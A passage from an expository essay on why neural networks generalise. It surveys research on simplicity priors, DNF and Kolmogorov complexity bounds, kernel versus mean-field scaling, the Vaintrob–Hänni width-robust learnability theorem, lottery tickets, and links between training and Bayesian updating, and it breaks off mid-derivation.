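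Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, drew $10^8$ random settings of the weights in a network with ten layers of 40 neurons. They used a network of this size so that any bias they found towards simple functions was not due to the network being unable to represent other functions. In earlier studies, nobody could change the strength of this bias much, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible for their good generalisation. With the smooth activation function tanh, the bias depends on the spread $\sigma_w$ of the initial weights. As $\sigma_w$ rises from 1 to 8, the network enters a chaotic regime and the bias weakens. In ReLU networks, the bias hardly changes with $\sigma_w$.

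The paper estimates that even at $\sigma_w = 8$, the simplest functions are about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. The networks still mostly produce complex functions at this setting because complex functions are so much more numerous. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$. If $P(f)$ falls like $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to produce a function of any complexity. Mingard and colleagues found nearly this flat pattern at $\sigma_w = 1$. If $P(f)$ falls only like $2^{-0.9K}$, functions that are 100 bits more complex are, as a group, about 1,000 times as likely.

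The difference carried over to trained networks. The researchers trained each kind of network on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starts, and tested it on the rest. When the target function was simple, the $\sigma_w = 8$ networks generalised much worse than the $\sigma_w = 1$ networks. They typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the $\sigma_w = 1$ networks typically learned functions simpler than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets.

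In another test, they discarded any learned function above a chosen complexity limit. They compared the networks with a learner that chose at random among the remaining functions that fit the training data. As they raised the limit past the complexity of the target, the random learner's error grew steadily, but the error of the $\sigma_w = 1$ networks barely changed. These networks could have produced more complex functions but mostly didn't. This is fairly strong evidence that the prior matters, but it is not conclusive, because a larger spread of initial weights also changes how a network trains.

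Sampling also has limits. Mingard (2025), in his thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, reports that the prior follows Zipf's law, meaning that a function's probability is inversely proportional to its probability rank. For seven-bit functions, the law gives the top function a probability of about 1.1%, and the millionth about one in 90 million. A sample of $10^8$ would therefore contain the millionth function about once and nearly all of the other $10^{38}$ never, so their probabilities have to be extrapolated. Zipf's law also describes only the shape of the distribution, so it would hold just as well if the functions were shuffled among the ranks and complicated ones came first.

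### Which kind of simplicity?

A Lempel-Ziv score is only a rough measure of complexity. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) identifies the exact complexity measure behind the preference for simple functions in a two-layer network with weights of −1, 0 and 1. The measure is based on disjunctive normal form (DNF), which writes a Boolean function as an OR of ANDs, such as "($x_1$ and $x_2$) or ($x_3$ and not $x_4$)". Each hidden neuron can compute one AND, and the output neuron can combine them with an OR. Mingard's thesis includes a proof that these networks and DNF expressions correspond one to one. A function's shortest DNF determines the smallest weight norm, a measure of the weights' overall size, with which the network can compute it. The prior exponentially favours functions with short DNFs, and weight decay,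 a common training penalty on large weights, strengthens this preference.

DNF length can differ greatly from program length. Parity, the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its input bits are 1, has a very short program that goes through the bits and flips the answer at every 1. Its shortest DNF for seven inputs has 64 terms, each containing all seven bits. Mingard found that functions with long DNFs are not learnable in this model, and he treats parity as a special case that generalises badly. Parity would therefore be easy to learn with Solomonoff induction even though this network's prior gives it very little weight, a mismatch that the one-sided inequality permits.

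Architectures that can loop should come closer to program length. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers Transformers that apply the same block over and over, with a growing memory and weights that are multiples of a fixed step $\delta$. He proves that, as the complexity of $f$ increases,

$$\min_{\theta \text{ computes } f} \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

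where $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. If every non-zero weight is $\pm\delta$, the left-hand side simply counts them. A function whose shortest program has a million bits would need about 50,000 non-zero weights, if the formula is already accurate at that size.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. A network with $n$ non-zero weights becomes a program that lists the weights and their positions. Each position takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so the program has about $n \log_2 n$ bits. To turn a program into a network, Musat stores the program's text in the pattern of zero and non-zero entries of a large matrix, again at about $\log_2 n$ bits per weight, and builds the rest of the network as an interpreter that reads and runs it. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a related result by Jacot for another architecture, the ResNet. Under certain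 assumptions, it links a norm of the weights to the size of the smallest Boolean circuit.

Musat's theorem is about the single smallest network that computes a function, whereas the Bayesian comparison depends on volume, and Musat's preliminary results on volume are mostly negative. Suppose one draws every weight independently from the same distribution and lets the network grow without limit. If the expected number of non-zero weights also grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. If it stays finite, almost every network fails to output anything. Defining a prior that shrinks exponentially with the minimum norm doesn't work either. There are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$, but the norm grows only like $K/\log_2 K$, so the penalty is too weak to offset their number and the probabilities don't add up to a finite total. Musat leaves open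 whether random networks with an unlimited number of non-zero weights might still yield a sensible prior over programs.

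## How the prior changes with network width

Musat's random networks grow without limit while the distribution of each weight stays the same. Theorists who study very wide networks usually shrink the weights as they add neurons, so that the signals between layers keep a constant size. How quickly the weights shrink strongly affects the prior.

Widening a network multiplies the circuits it could contain. If a circuit needs five neurons from one layer, a layer of 100 neurons offers about 75 million ways to choose them, and a layer of 1,000 offers about 8 trillion. The extra circuits include useful ones, but also useless ones that happen to match some of the training labels. A very wide network can therefore fit its training data either by changing its hidden layers until they contain the right circuit, or by leaving them random and reweighting the circuits already there. The scale of the weights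 determines which has more prior probability.

### The kernel limit

Under the standard scaling, a neuron with $N$ inputs starts with random incoming weights whose variance is proportional to $1/N$. As $N$ goes to infinity, training hardly changes the hidden neurons' outputs, or features, and amounts to linear regression on fixed random features. In this lazy regime, the network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights.

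The regression depends on the features only through a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs look to the untrained network:

$$K(x,x') = \mathbb{E}\,[\varphi(x)\,\varphi(x')],$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is the output of a random last-layer neuron on input $x$. With training inputs $X$ and labels $y$, the fitted function is

$$f(x) = K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,y.$$

Each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. Training all layers by gradient descent gives a somewhat different kernel, the neural tangent kernel, but the architecture and the distribution of initial parameters fix both kernels before any labels are used. Even if the labels depend on only three of a hundred input bits, the network can't adapt its measure of similarity to ignore the other 97.

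*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) cites proofs that fixed-kernel methods need more than polynomially many examples to learn some functions that small networks can compute, such as parity. Kernel methods can still do well on ordinary data. In a large experimental comparison in 2020, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues found that they beat finite fully connected networks but lost to finite convolutional networks, which scan an image with small repeated filters. The comparison also found that weight decay and large learning rates make finite networks behave differently from the infinite-width limit. Both are common in practice, so even a wide network may be far from this limit.

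### Hebbar's ensemble prior

In *Infinite-width MLPs as an "ensemble prior"*, Hebbar (2023) uses a toy model to estimate the disadvantage of frozen features. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a fully connected feedforward network.) The model has $n$ training examples labelled +1 or −1 and a very large number of neurons in its last hidden layer. A fraction $p$ of these neurons are perfect features, which output the right label on every example. The rest output +1 or −1 with equal probability. Gradient descent, starting from zero weights, finds the combination of neurons that fits the labels with the smallest sum of squared weights.

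In that solution, each feature's weight is proportional to its overlap with the labels, the number of examples it gets right minus the number it gets wrong. A perfect feature has an overlap of $n$, and a random one typically has an overlap of about $\sqrt{n}$ in either direction. A feature's contribution to the fit is proportional to its weight times its overlap, which comes to $n^2$ for a perfect feature and $n$ on average for a random one. The perfect features together supply a share

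$$\frac{pn}{pn + 1 - p}$$

of the output, which exceeds one half only if $p$ is larger than about $1/n$. Hebbar defines the complexity $C$ of the perfect feature by $p = 2^{-C}$, so it dominates only when there are more than about $2^C$ examples. A 20-bit feature needs a million, and even a trillion examples would only be enough for features of about 40 bits.

A Bayesian mixture over the same features would need only about $C$ examples, or 20 instead of a million. Each example eliminates half of the surviving random features, so after $n$ examples the survivors hold about $2^{-n}$ of the prior weight. The perfect features hold about $2^{-C}$, so they take over once $n$ passes $C$. Regression only weights features by their overlap with the labels, so a perfect feature's advantage grows much more slowly. With 10,000 examples, it gets about 100 times the weight of a typical random feature, which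 isn't enough if the random ones are a million times as common.

Hebbar calls this an ensemble prior because it favours combinations of many simple features that needn't be good individually. This closely resembles Hänni's picture of many weak circuits whose outputs add up. In the lazy regime, the network aggregates circuits but barely selects among them, and the result can be much worse than Solomonoff induction.

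The exponential requirement concerns the size of the output, not its sign. In the limit of infinite width, the coin-flip features cancel out on a new input, leaving only the perfect features' contribution, which is small but has the right sign. A classifier that used only the sign would therefore get every new example right, even with far fewer than $2^C$ training examples. Real networks are likely to do worse, because their competing features give similar answers on similar inputs, so they don't cancel on new ones and can outweigh a small correct signal.

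Hebbar also ran small experiments with four training points in two dimensions. Narrow networks produced many different functions, most of them simple and jagged. As he widened the networks, the runs converged on a smooth function that he thinks would need a much larger circuit. He expected that a different initialisation or regularisation would probably fix this.

### Mean-field scaling

One such fix is to shrink the output of the last layer. Let $\varphi_i(x)$ be the output of neuron $i$ in the last hidden layer, and draw its output weight $\alpha_i$ from a standard normal distribution. The two scalings differ in the factor in front of the sum:

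$$f_{\text{standard}}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N \alpha_i\,\varphi_i(x), \qquad f_{\text{mean-field}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \alpha_i\,\varphi_i(x).$$

We can measure how unlikely a solution is under the prior by minus the natural logarithm of its prior probability, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). As a rough example, suppose that under the standard scaling, the solution that reweights the random features to fit the labels measures 20,000 nats. This figure doesn't grow with width, because the change is spread across $N$ neurons and each output weight has to shift by only about $1/\sqrt N$.

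Suppose that a neuron with the right incoming weights would compute the labels by itself, and that the prior penalty for those weights is 50 nats per neuron. If $M$ neurons have them, each needs an output weight of $\sqrt N/M$, and the total penalty is $N/(2M) + 50M$ nats. Choosing $M$ to minimise this gives $10\sqrt N$ nats. The useful circuit's penalty is therefore 1,000 nats at a width of 10,000, much less than for reweighting, but 100,000 nats at a width of 100 million, where reweighting has the smaller penalty.

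Under mean-field scaling, output weights have to be $\sqrt N$ times as large to have the same effect. The prior penalty is now $20{,}000N$ nats for reweighting and $10N$ nats for the useful circuit. This ratio of 2,000 is the same at every width, so the prior continues to favour the circuit, and the hidden layers learn from the labels even in the infinite limit.

Both costs grow in proportion to $N$, so Vaintrob and Hänni divide by $N$ to get a measure that doesn't depend on width. Let $\mathbf L(\theta)$ be the mean squared error over all inputs of the network with weights $\theta$, and let $\pi_N$ be the prior at width $N$. The reduced entropy of a target function $y$ at tolerance $\varepsilon$ is

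$$s_\infty(y,\varepsilon) = \limsup_{N\to\infty}\; -\frac{1}{N}\log \pi_N(\mathbf L \le \varepsilon).$$

If $s_\infty = 100$, a random network with 10,000 neurons per layer has a chance of roughly $e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ of computing the target. In a mean-field network, the volume term in Bushnaq's bound also grows in proportion to the width, so the bound becomes useless for very wide networks, and a guarantee at infinite width needs a different argument.

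### The width-robust learnability theorem

Vaintrob and Hänni consider targets that take $d$ input bits, each +1 or −1, and return a number between −1 and 1. A quantity is polynomial if it is at most some fixed power of $d$. With 100 bits, $d^3$ is a million, while the number of possible inputs is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. They fix the number $L$ of weight layers and take a family of targets, one for each $d$. According to their theorem, the following conditions are equivalent:

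- The infinite-width network reaches a small expected error from polynomially many random examples.
- A network of some polynomial width also does so.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target to small error.

Each condition holds exactly when the reduced entropy is polynomial in $d$. The third condition, that a small network for the target exists, doesn't involve learning. If such a network exists, an infinitely wide Bayesian learner needs only a polynomial amount of data to predict well, even though it has infinitely many other ways to fit that data.

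"Bayesian" has a special meaning here. The learner draws its weights from a Gibbs posterior, which multiplies the prior by a factor that rewards a low training error $\hat{\mathbf L}_D$:

$$\pi(\theta \mid D) \;\propto\; e^{-N\bar\beta\,\hat{\mathbf L}_D(\theta)}\;\pi_N(\theta).$$

The constant $\bar\beta$ controls the emphasis on fitting the data, and the factor $N$ increases that emphasis with width. Without this factor, a fixed data set could never outweigh a prior penalty that grows like $N$. The learner isn't a plain Bayesian mixture, because it weights the same data more heavily as the network gets wider, whereas a Solomonoff inductor counts each observation once.

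The theorem also assumes a fully connected network with biases, independent Gaussian priors on the weights, noiseless labels and uniformly random inputs. The activation function must be bounded, have a bounded slope and not be a polynomial. This excludes ReLU, but not a ReLU capped at a high value. Vaintrob thinks weaker assumptions could replace the bounded activations and uniform Boolean inputs. The theorem needs its particular prior scaling, because parity is a counterexample under the standard scaling. The paper is a recent preprint that still needs independent checking, and it takes the existence of the infinite-width limit from earlier work. Its authors used language models to draft parts of it, including some lemma statements, and say they reviewed the mathematics themselves.

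Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, connect prior probability and data in a related way. They show that the number of training examples $P$ must satisfy roughly

$$P \gtrsim -\frac{2\kappa}{k}\,\log \Pr(A \ge \alpha),$$

where $A$ measures how well a random network's output aligns with the target, $\alpha$ is close to 1, $\kappa$ determines how much training error the learner tolerates, and $k$ is usually of order one. Functions that are rarer under the prior therefore need more data. The bound becomes trivial as $\kappa$ goes to zero, and the researchers only conjecture that a larger effective value should then take its place. It is also only a necessary condition for learning, while Vaintrob and Hänni give a sufficient one as well.

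### Cloning a small network

To prove that a small network for the target keeps the reduced entropy low, Vaintrob and Hänni copy it into a much wider one. Let $W$ be the weight matrix between two hidden layers. Cloning replaces it with a $k$-by-$k$ block of copies, each divided by $k$:

$$W' = \frac{1}{k}\begin{pmatrix} W & \cdots & W\\ \vdots & \ddots & \vdots\\ W & \cdots & W\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each of the $k^2$ blocks contributes $1/k^2$ of the original sum, so the norm stays the same. The outputs also stay the same. If the previous layer's activations are $k$ repetitions of a vector $z$, every row of blocks computes $k \cdot \frac1k Wz = Wz$, so the next layer is again $k$ repetitions of the original one.

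For example, take $W = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}$ and $k=2$. The cloned matrix has 16 entries, each half the original entry it copies, and the squared entries of both matrices add up to 30. The input $(1, 0.5)$ gives $(2, 5)$ in the small network, and the doubled input $(1, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$ gives $(2, 5, 2, 5)$ in the large one. At the first layer, the copies keep their full weights because the input bits aren't repeated. At the last layer, the network averages over the copies.

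A random draw never produces exact clones, so the proof allows a small error $\rho$. If the original network has width $w$, only about $d + w + 1$ numbers per neuron have to be close to their target values. The negative log probability of this under the prior is roughly $(d+w+1)\ln(1/\rho)$ nats per neuron, plus a term for the size of the target values. With $d=20$, $w=50$ and $\rho = 0.001$, the first term is about 490 nats per neuron, whatever the width of the larger network. All other combinations of weights can stay random because they act only on the tiny differences between clones of the same neuron.

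### Subsampling a wide network

The proof of the opposite direction starts with an infinitely wide network that has learned the target and extracts a small one. The output is an average over neurons, so a random sample of neurons should give nearly the same output. If the input has 100 bits and each neuron contributes a number between −1 and 1, a standard bound on sampling errors shows that about 15,000 neurons are enough to get within 0.1 of the full average on all $2^{100}$ inputs at once, with 99% probability. The required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

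Hidden layers are harder because errors in one layer carry over into the next. If the weights shrink faster than in the mean-field limit, learning reduces to finding the network with the smallest weight norm, and sampling is enough if outliers are handled with some care. Exactly at the mean-field scaling, entropy matters as much as the norm. A solution that leaves most combinations of weights random has more posterior probability because more weight settings produce it. Each hidden neuron then carries a label-dependent signal mixed with random variation in a very large number of weak directions, and a small sample can't preserve all of these directions.

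Deleting this random variation would change the function. Suppose a neuron outputs nearly +1 for positive input and nearly −1 for negative input, and receives a signal of 0.5 plus standard normal noise. The average output over many such neurons is about 0.38, whereas without the noise it would be nearly 1.

Vaintrob and Hänni therefore divide each layer's kernel into directions of different strength. The strengths add up to at most 1, so no more than 1,000 directions can have a strength of 0.001 or more. The sampled neurons reproduce the strong, "active" directions. In the weaker, "lazy" directions, they replace the learned values with fresh noise from the prior. If the strengths there are below $\lambda_0$, this replacement changes the average of any bounded, smoothly varying function of the values at $p$ inputs by at most $p\sqrt{\lambda_0}\,c$, where $c$ measures how strongly the training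 error influences those directions. Since $c$ is polynomial, a low enough cutoff makes the change negligible.

The resulting small network agrees closely with the infinite one on every input, so a classical argument can prove generalisation. Every function the infinite network is likely to learn is close to some member of a fixed class of small networks. With polynomially many examples, training error is close to true error for every member of that class at once. Cloning shows that the prior gives accurate networks enough weight for the Gibbs posterior to reach a low training error, so the true error is low too.

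### Neurons with jobs

Mean-field theory treats the neurons of a layer as independent draws from one distribution. Vaintrob argues that it can still describe an algorithm in which many neurons work together, although people often conclude that it can't. In Vaintrob's informal picture, every neuron has a role from a finite list, and the weight between two neurons in neighbouring layers is drawn from a distribution that depends on their roles. In a network that has learned a Boolean circuit, a role might be to compute one particular gate, and neurons with that role take input from the neurons that compute the gate's inputs.

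The neurons' weights are independent only given this shared structure of jobs and the connections between them. If the structure is unknown, one neuron's weights are evidence about which structure the network has learned, and so about all the other neurons. The number of possible jobs depends on the training data, not the width, so a wider network has more neurons per job. In the mathematical version, the layers' kernels take the place of the list of jobs.

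Neurons with the same role are noisy copies of one part of a circuit, and averaging over them removes the noise. A Bayesian mixture instead averages over competing hypotheses about the data. A mean-field network could still contain several different circuits that compute the same answer, but the theorem doesn't show whether it does.

The picture also depends on having many neurons doing each job. Rubin and colleagues distinguish networks in which a whole layer strengthens a useful feature from those in which particular neurons specialise in it. Vaintrob expects such specialisation to cause problems in networks that aren't very wide, where a circuit may rely on a single neuron with no copies to average over. He also conjectures that simple circuits inside a large network might each behave like a separate mean-field network, after accounting for the weight norm they share.

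### Limits of the theorem

The bounds get much worse with depth because the theorem's exponents grow in proportion to $L$. If each layer multiplied the required number of examples by $d^2$, a task with 100 input bits would need $10^8$ examples with two layers and $10^{40}$ with ten. For now, the result has practical meaning only for shallow networks, but Vaintrob hopes to remove the dependence on depth by limiting how sharply the network's layers can respond to small changes.

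Even at fixed depth, the theorem is much coarser than the guarantee for Solomonoff induction. A Solomonoff inductor's loss is at most $k$ bits more than that of any $k$-bit program, whereas the theorem allows a network of width $w$ to need $w^3$ or $w^{20}$ examples. At limited precision, a polynomial-width network is roughly a Boolean circuit of polynomial size, so the prior favours small circuits rather than short programs. Vaintrob and Hänni don't claim that these networks correspond exactly to the standard classes of Boolean circuits, because their constructions don't track depth closely enough. They have announced a companion paper on widths between polynomial and infinite and on stronger scalings.

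The theorem also doesn't cover gradient descent. A commenter on *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, a short post about a talk by Hänni on this work, asked whether the result means a stack of ordinary layers can learn the parity of 1,000 bits. The reply was that it can with Bayesian learning but not with gradient descent.

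## Training as selection and reweighting of subnetworks

If gradient descent selects circuits, the single random network it starts from must contain the candidates, or acquire them soon afterwards.

### Lottery tickets

Engineers can often delete more than 90% of a trained network's weights without hurting its accuracy, but the small network that remains usually does worse if they retrain it from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found small networks that could be retrained to match the full network. They trained a randomly initialised network, deleted the weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the surviving weights to their values from before training, and trained again. They usually did this in rounds, deleting about 20% of the remaining weights each time. They called the resulting subnetwork a winning ticket if it matched the full network's test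 accuracy without needing more training steps.

The first network tested in "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" had 266,000 weights and learned to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST. With 21% of its weights left, it reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% left, its test accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher. Its performance fell back to the full network's only when 3.6% were left. Winning tickets, as the paper calls these pruned networks, were also found in small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They learned up to 3.5 times as fast as the full networks, and their test accuracy was up to 3.5 percentage points higher.

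As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the surviving connections but gave them new random values. With 21% of the weights remaining, the ticket with its original values learned 2.5 times as fast as the control and was half a percentage point more accurate, so the pattern of connections alone doesn't explain its success. The winning weights also moved further during training than the other weights, so the untrained network contained good starting points for circuits rather than finished ones.

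The experiment can identify a winning ticket only after a full training run, which determines which weights to keep. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that ordinary training "seeks out and trains a well-initialized subnetwork". If so, larger networks would be easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. Frankle and Carbin acknowledged that they hadn't tested this conjecture.

In deeper networks, their method found winning tickets only at low learning rates or when the learning rate rose gradually at the start. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) showed that it also failed on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The pruned and reset version of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, reached 73.7% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for new random values and 73.1% for random pruning. The full network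 was 2.4 points more accurate than the pruned and reset version. The method worked again when the weights were reset to their values from slightly later in training, about 5% of the way through for ResNet-50 and 1 or 2% for two smaller networks.

Frankle et al. (2020) trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights but showed them the data in different random orders. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If the error stays flat, both copies have ended in the same low-error region. When the copies split at initialisation, every network except the small MNIST one failed this test, and the error along the line rose to that of random guessing. Copies that trained together for a short time before splitting passed. At high levels of pruning, subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only if they passed the same test.

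In these larger networks, the initial weights alone don't determine which solution training selects. The order of the data during the first few per cent of training also matters, whereas a posterior over fixed hypotheses doesn't depend on data order. Useful subnetworks seem to form during this early period, but one pruning method's failure to find a good subnetwork before training doesn't show that none exists.

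### Good subnetworks without training

A large enough random network contains subnetworks, called strong lottery tickets, that work before any training. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes an early demonstration by Ramanujan and colleagues. In a random Wide ResNet-50, they found a subnetwork that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet, without changing the value of any weight they kept.

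Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that such subnetworks exist for any target ReLU network whose weights are not too large. A random network with twice as many layers as the target, if it is wide enough, very probably contains a subnetwork whose output stays within $\varepsilon$ of the target's on every input of bounded size. The required width is only polynomial in the size of the problem and in $1/\varepsilon$. The subnetwork has as many weights as the target, up to a constant factor.

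The proof builds the target one weight at a time. Suppose a target neuron multiplies one of its inputs by 0.3. In the random network, that input can reach the corresponding neuron by many two-step paths, each through a different hidden neuron. A path multiplies a positive signal by the product of its two random weights if the hidden neuron passes it on. If the weights are uniform between −1 and 1, about one path in 170 has two positive weights with a product within 0.01 of 0.3. With 1,000 hidden neurons, the chance that no path qualifies is about 1 in 400. Pruning keeps one suitable path for positive inputs and another for negative ones, and deletes the rest.

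Pensia and colleagues later reduced the required width by keeping several paths and summing them. Twenty random numbers have about a million subsets, so one of them probably has a sum very close to any moderate target value. The number of spare weights per target weight then grows only like $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of inputs (Ferré, Giroire and colleagues, 2026, *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*).

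These theorems show that the pool of candidates is large, but they give no reason to expect good generalisation, because a pool that contains an approximation to every small network also contains all the wrong ones. In the example, choosing one path out of 170 takes about 7.4 bits, and writing down a weight between −1 and 1 to the same precision takes about 6.6, so almost all the information about the target is in the choice of which path to keep. Solomonoff induction starts from an even larger pool, containing everything computable, but its guarantee depends on the weights it gives to the pool's members.

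The results also depend on whether pruning removes whole neurons or individual weights. Malach and colleagues proved that pruning only whole neurons from a network with one hidden layer is no more powerful than training the output weights on frozen random features, so it has the same weakness as the kernel limit. Ferré and colleagues studied the simplest target, a single ReLU neuron with $d$ inputs and no bias, approximated to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. When all the output weights are 1, pruning whole neurons requires a random layer whose width is at least proportional to $d/\varepsilon$, unless the width is exponential in $d$. Pruning individual weights requires a width of about $d\log(d/\varepsilon)$. Ignoring constants, 100 inputs and a tolerance of 0.001 give a width of 100,000 for pruning neurons and about 1,200 for pruning weights.

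A random network is unlikely to contain a useful circuit as a set of ready-made neurons. Each ReLU neuron puts a bend in the output, so the kept neurons have to place one bend where the target bends and cancel all the others. Assembling a circuit from individual connections is much easier, but this is closer to building a circuit than to selecting one.

Finding a strong ticket is a separate problem. Malach and colleagues note that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best subnetwork for every data distribution, because such an algorithm would also solve a learning problem known to be hard. Real data may be easier. *Double-Scoring* (2026) treats the existence of strong tickets as settled and reports a modification of Ramanujan's method that reliably extracts them with about as much computation as ordinary training. Such methods learn a score for each weight and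 use it to decide which to keep, so the search is itself a form of training. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends research on strong tickets to the attention layers of Transformers. But ordinary gradient descent changes the values of the weights, so success at pruning doesn't confirm the conjecture that gradient descent works by finding such subnetworks.

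### Training speed and marginal likelihood

A Bayesian mixture selects by gradually shifting weight among its components. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020) looked for a similar process in gradient descent. They started from the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model assigns to the whole training set, averaged over the prior on its parameters. If two models have equal prior probability, the ratio of their marginal likelihoods equals their posterior odds.

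As in the proof of the mixture bound, a learner's successive log losses add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that it gives to all the data:

$$-\log P(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P(D_i \mid D_{<i}),$$

where $D_{<i}$ stands for the examples before the $i$-th. Each term on the right is the log loss on the next example for a learner that has already updated on the earlier ones, so the sum is the area under a learning curve. In the first section's example of three predictors, the mixture's total loss was 2.03 bits. The prior average of the probabilities that the three predictors gave to the whole sequence is 0.245, and $-\log_2 0.245$ is also 2.03.

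A model that predicts well after only a few examples has a small area under its loss curve, and therefore a high marginal likelihood. If its total loss is 10 bits below another model's, the posterior odds favour it by about 1,000 to one.

The match is inexact because a trained network is a single setting of the weights, not an average over the posterior. In the same example, a predictor drawn at random from the prior has an average loss of 1.37 bits on the first observation, compared with 1 bit for the mixture. Summing such sampled losses gives only a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. The gap is larger when individual examples change the posterior a lot, and averaging the predictions of several samples narrows it.

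For some linear models, gradient descent from a random start produces an exact posterior sample. A modified form of training does the same for infinitely wide networks in the lazy regime. The procedure has to train to convergence on the first example, then on the first two, and so on. An ordinary training run of a finite network doesn't do this, so Lyle and colleagues only conjecture that its summed training loss plays a similar role.

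### Do better predictors get more weight?

Lyle and colleagues next considered several models whose predictions feed into a linear layer fitted to the target by least squares. If the models' errors are independent and their predictions are equally well aligned with the target, the weight of model $i$ is proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the size of its error. The model with the largest weight then also has the best lower bound on marginal likelihood. This result depends on independence, because a linear layer can combine two poor models that err in opposite directions so that their errors cancel.

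Even when the two methods agree on the best model, they can weight the models very differently. Suppose two models' predictions equal the right answers plus independent errors with variances of 1 and 2. Regression gives the better model twice the weight of the other, however many examples there are. A Bayesian comparison that treats the models as fixed predictors with a noise variance of 1 favours the better one by 50 nats after 100 examples, or odds of about $5 \times 10^{21}$ to one. Regression has the same weakness in Hebbar's toy model.

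In tests on linear models, the ranking still held when the conditions were only approximately met. In one test, only the first 15 of 30 input features carried information, and the candidate models used different numbers of features. The model with exactly 15 had the highest marginal likelihood, the highest lower bound and the largest regression weight. In all three tests, the regression weights agreed with the marginal likelihood on the best model if each model made its predictions before training on the corresponding labels. When the models had already trained on the labels, the agreement was inconsistent.

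The researchers then trained fully connected and convolutional networks of various sizes on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing, with a linear layer that combined their logits. Networks with lower test error received larger weights, and a low summed training loss went with a low test loss. Both results held whether the networks learned from the combined prediction, so that each trained on the error the others had left, or each learned only from its own error. The second case is better evidence of selection, because a network's weight in the combination couldn't affect how well it learned.

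To look for the same effect inside a single network, they trained one with two hidden layers of 200 neurons. For each type of clothing, they ranked the neurons of the last hidden layer by the final size of their outgoing weights and divided them into groups of ten. At different points in training, they measured the loss of a simple classifier that tried to recognise that type from each group's outputs. Groups with larger final weights had lower losses summed over these points, and the same trend appeared on CIFAR-10.

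This fits the idea that gradient descent favours better circuits, but the causation could run the other way. The gradient that reaches a hidden neuron is proportional to its outgoing weights, so a neuron that starts with large ones may learn faster and become more predictive. The groups are also only neurons of similar rank and needn't carry out any identifiable computation. Lyle and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. Lyle's later thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022), again connects training speed with Bayesian model selection and uses this connection to derive performance estimators for neural networks.

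### One ensemble member per weight

*Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble* (Benjamin, Pehle and Daruwalla, 2024) gives a much closer formal match between training and Bayesian updating. It shows that a slightly perturbed classifier is approximately a mixture with one member for each of its weights.

Start from a network with weights $W^{(0)}$ that gives label $y$ the probability $p_0(y\mid x)$. Change each weight $w_i$ by a small amount $\Delta w_i$. To first order, the new probability is

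$$p(y\mid x) \approx p_0(y\mid x) + \sum_i \Delta w_i\,\frac{\partial p_0(y\mid x)}{\partial w_i}.$$

Let $s_i$ be the sign of $\Delta w_i$, and let $z = \sum_i |\Delta w_i|$ be the total size of the changes. The fractions $|\Delta w_i|/z$ add up to 1, so $p_0$ can move inside the sum:

$$p(y\mid x) \approx \sum_i \frac{|\Delta w_i|}{z}\; p_i(y\mid x), \qquad p_i(y\mid x) = p_0(y\mid x) + z\,s_i\,\frac{\partial p_0(y\mid x)}{\partial w_i}.$$

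Each $p_i$ is one member of the ensemble, which Benjamin and colleagues call a neural tangent expert. Its probabilities over the labels add up to 1 because increasing one label's probability decreases the others by the same total amount. They can't be negative if $zL < 1$, where $L$ bounds the gradients of the log-probabilities.

Suppose the original network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6. One weight rises by 0.03 and has a derivative of 2, and another falls by 0.01 and has a derivative of −4. The linear approximation gives $0.6 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.70$. In the ensemble version, $z = 0.04$, and two members with ensemble weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give "cat" probabilities of 0.68 and 0.76. Their weighted average is also 0.70.

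### The posterior update as a gradient step

If $|\Delta w_i|/z$ is the posterior weight of member $i$, Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability that the member gives to each new label. After cancelling the factor $p_0$, which all the members share, this leaves

$$|\Delta w_i| \;\leftarrow\; |\Delta w_i|\,(1 - z\,s_i\,g_i),$$

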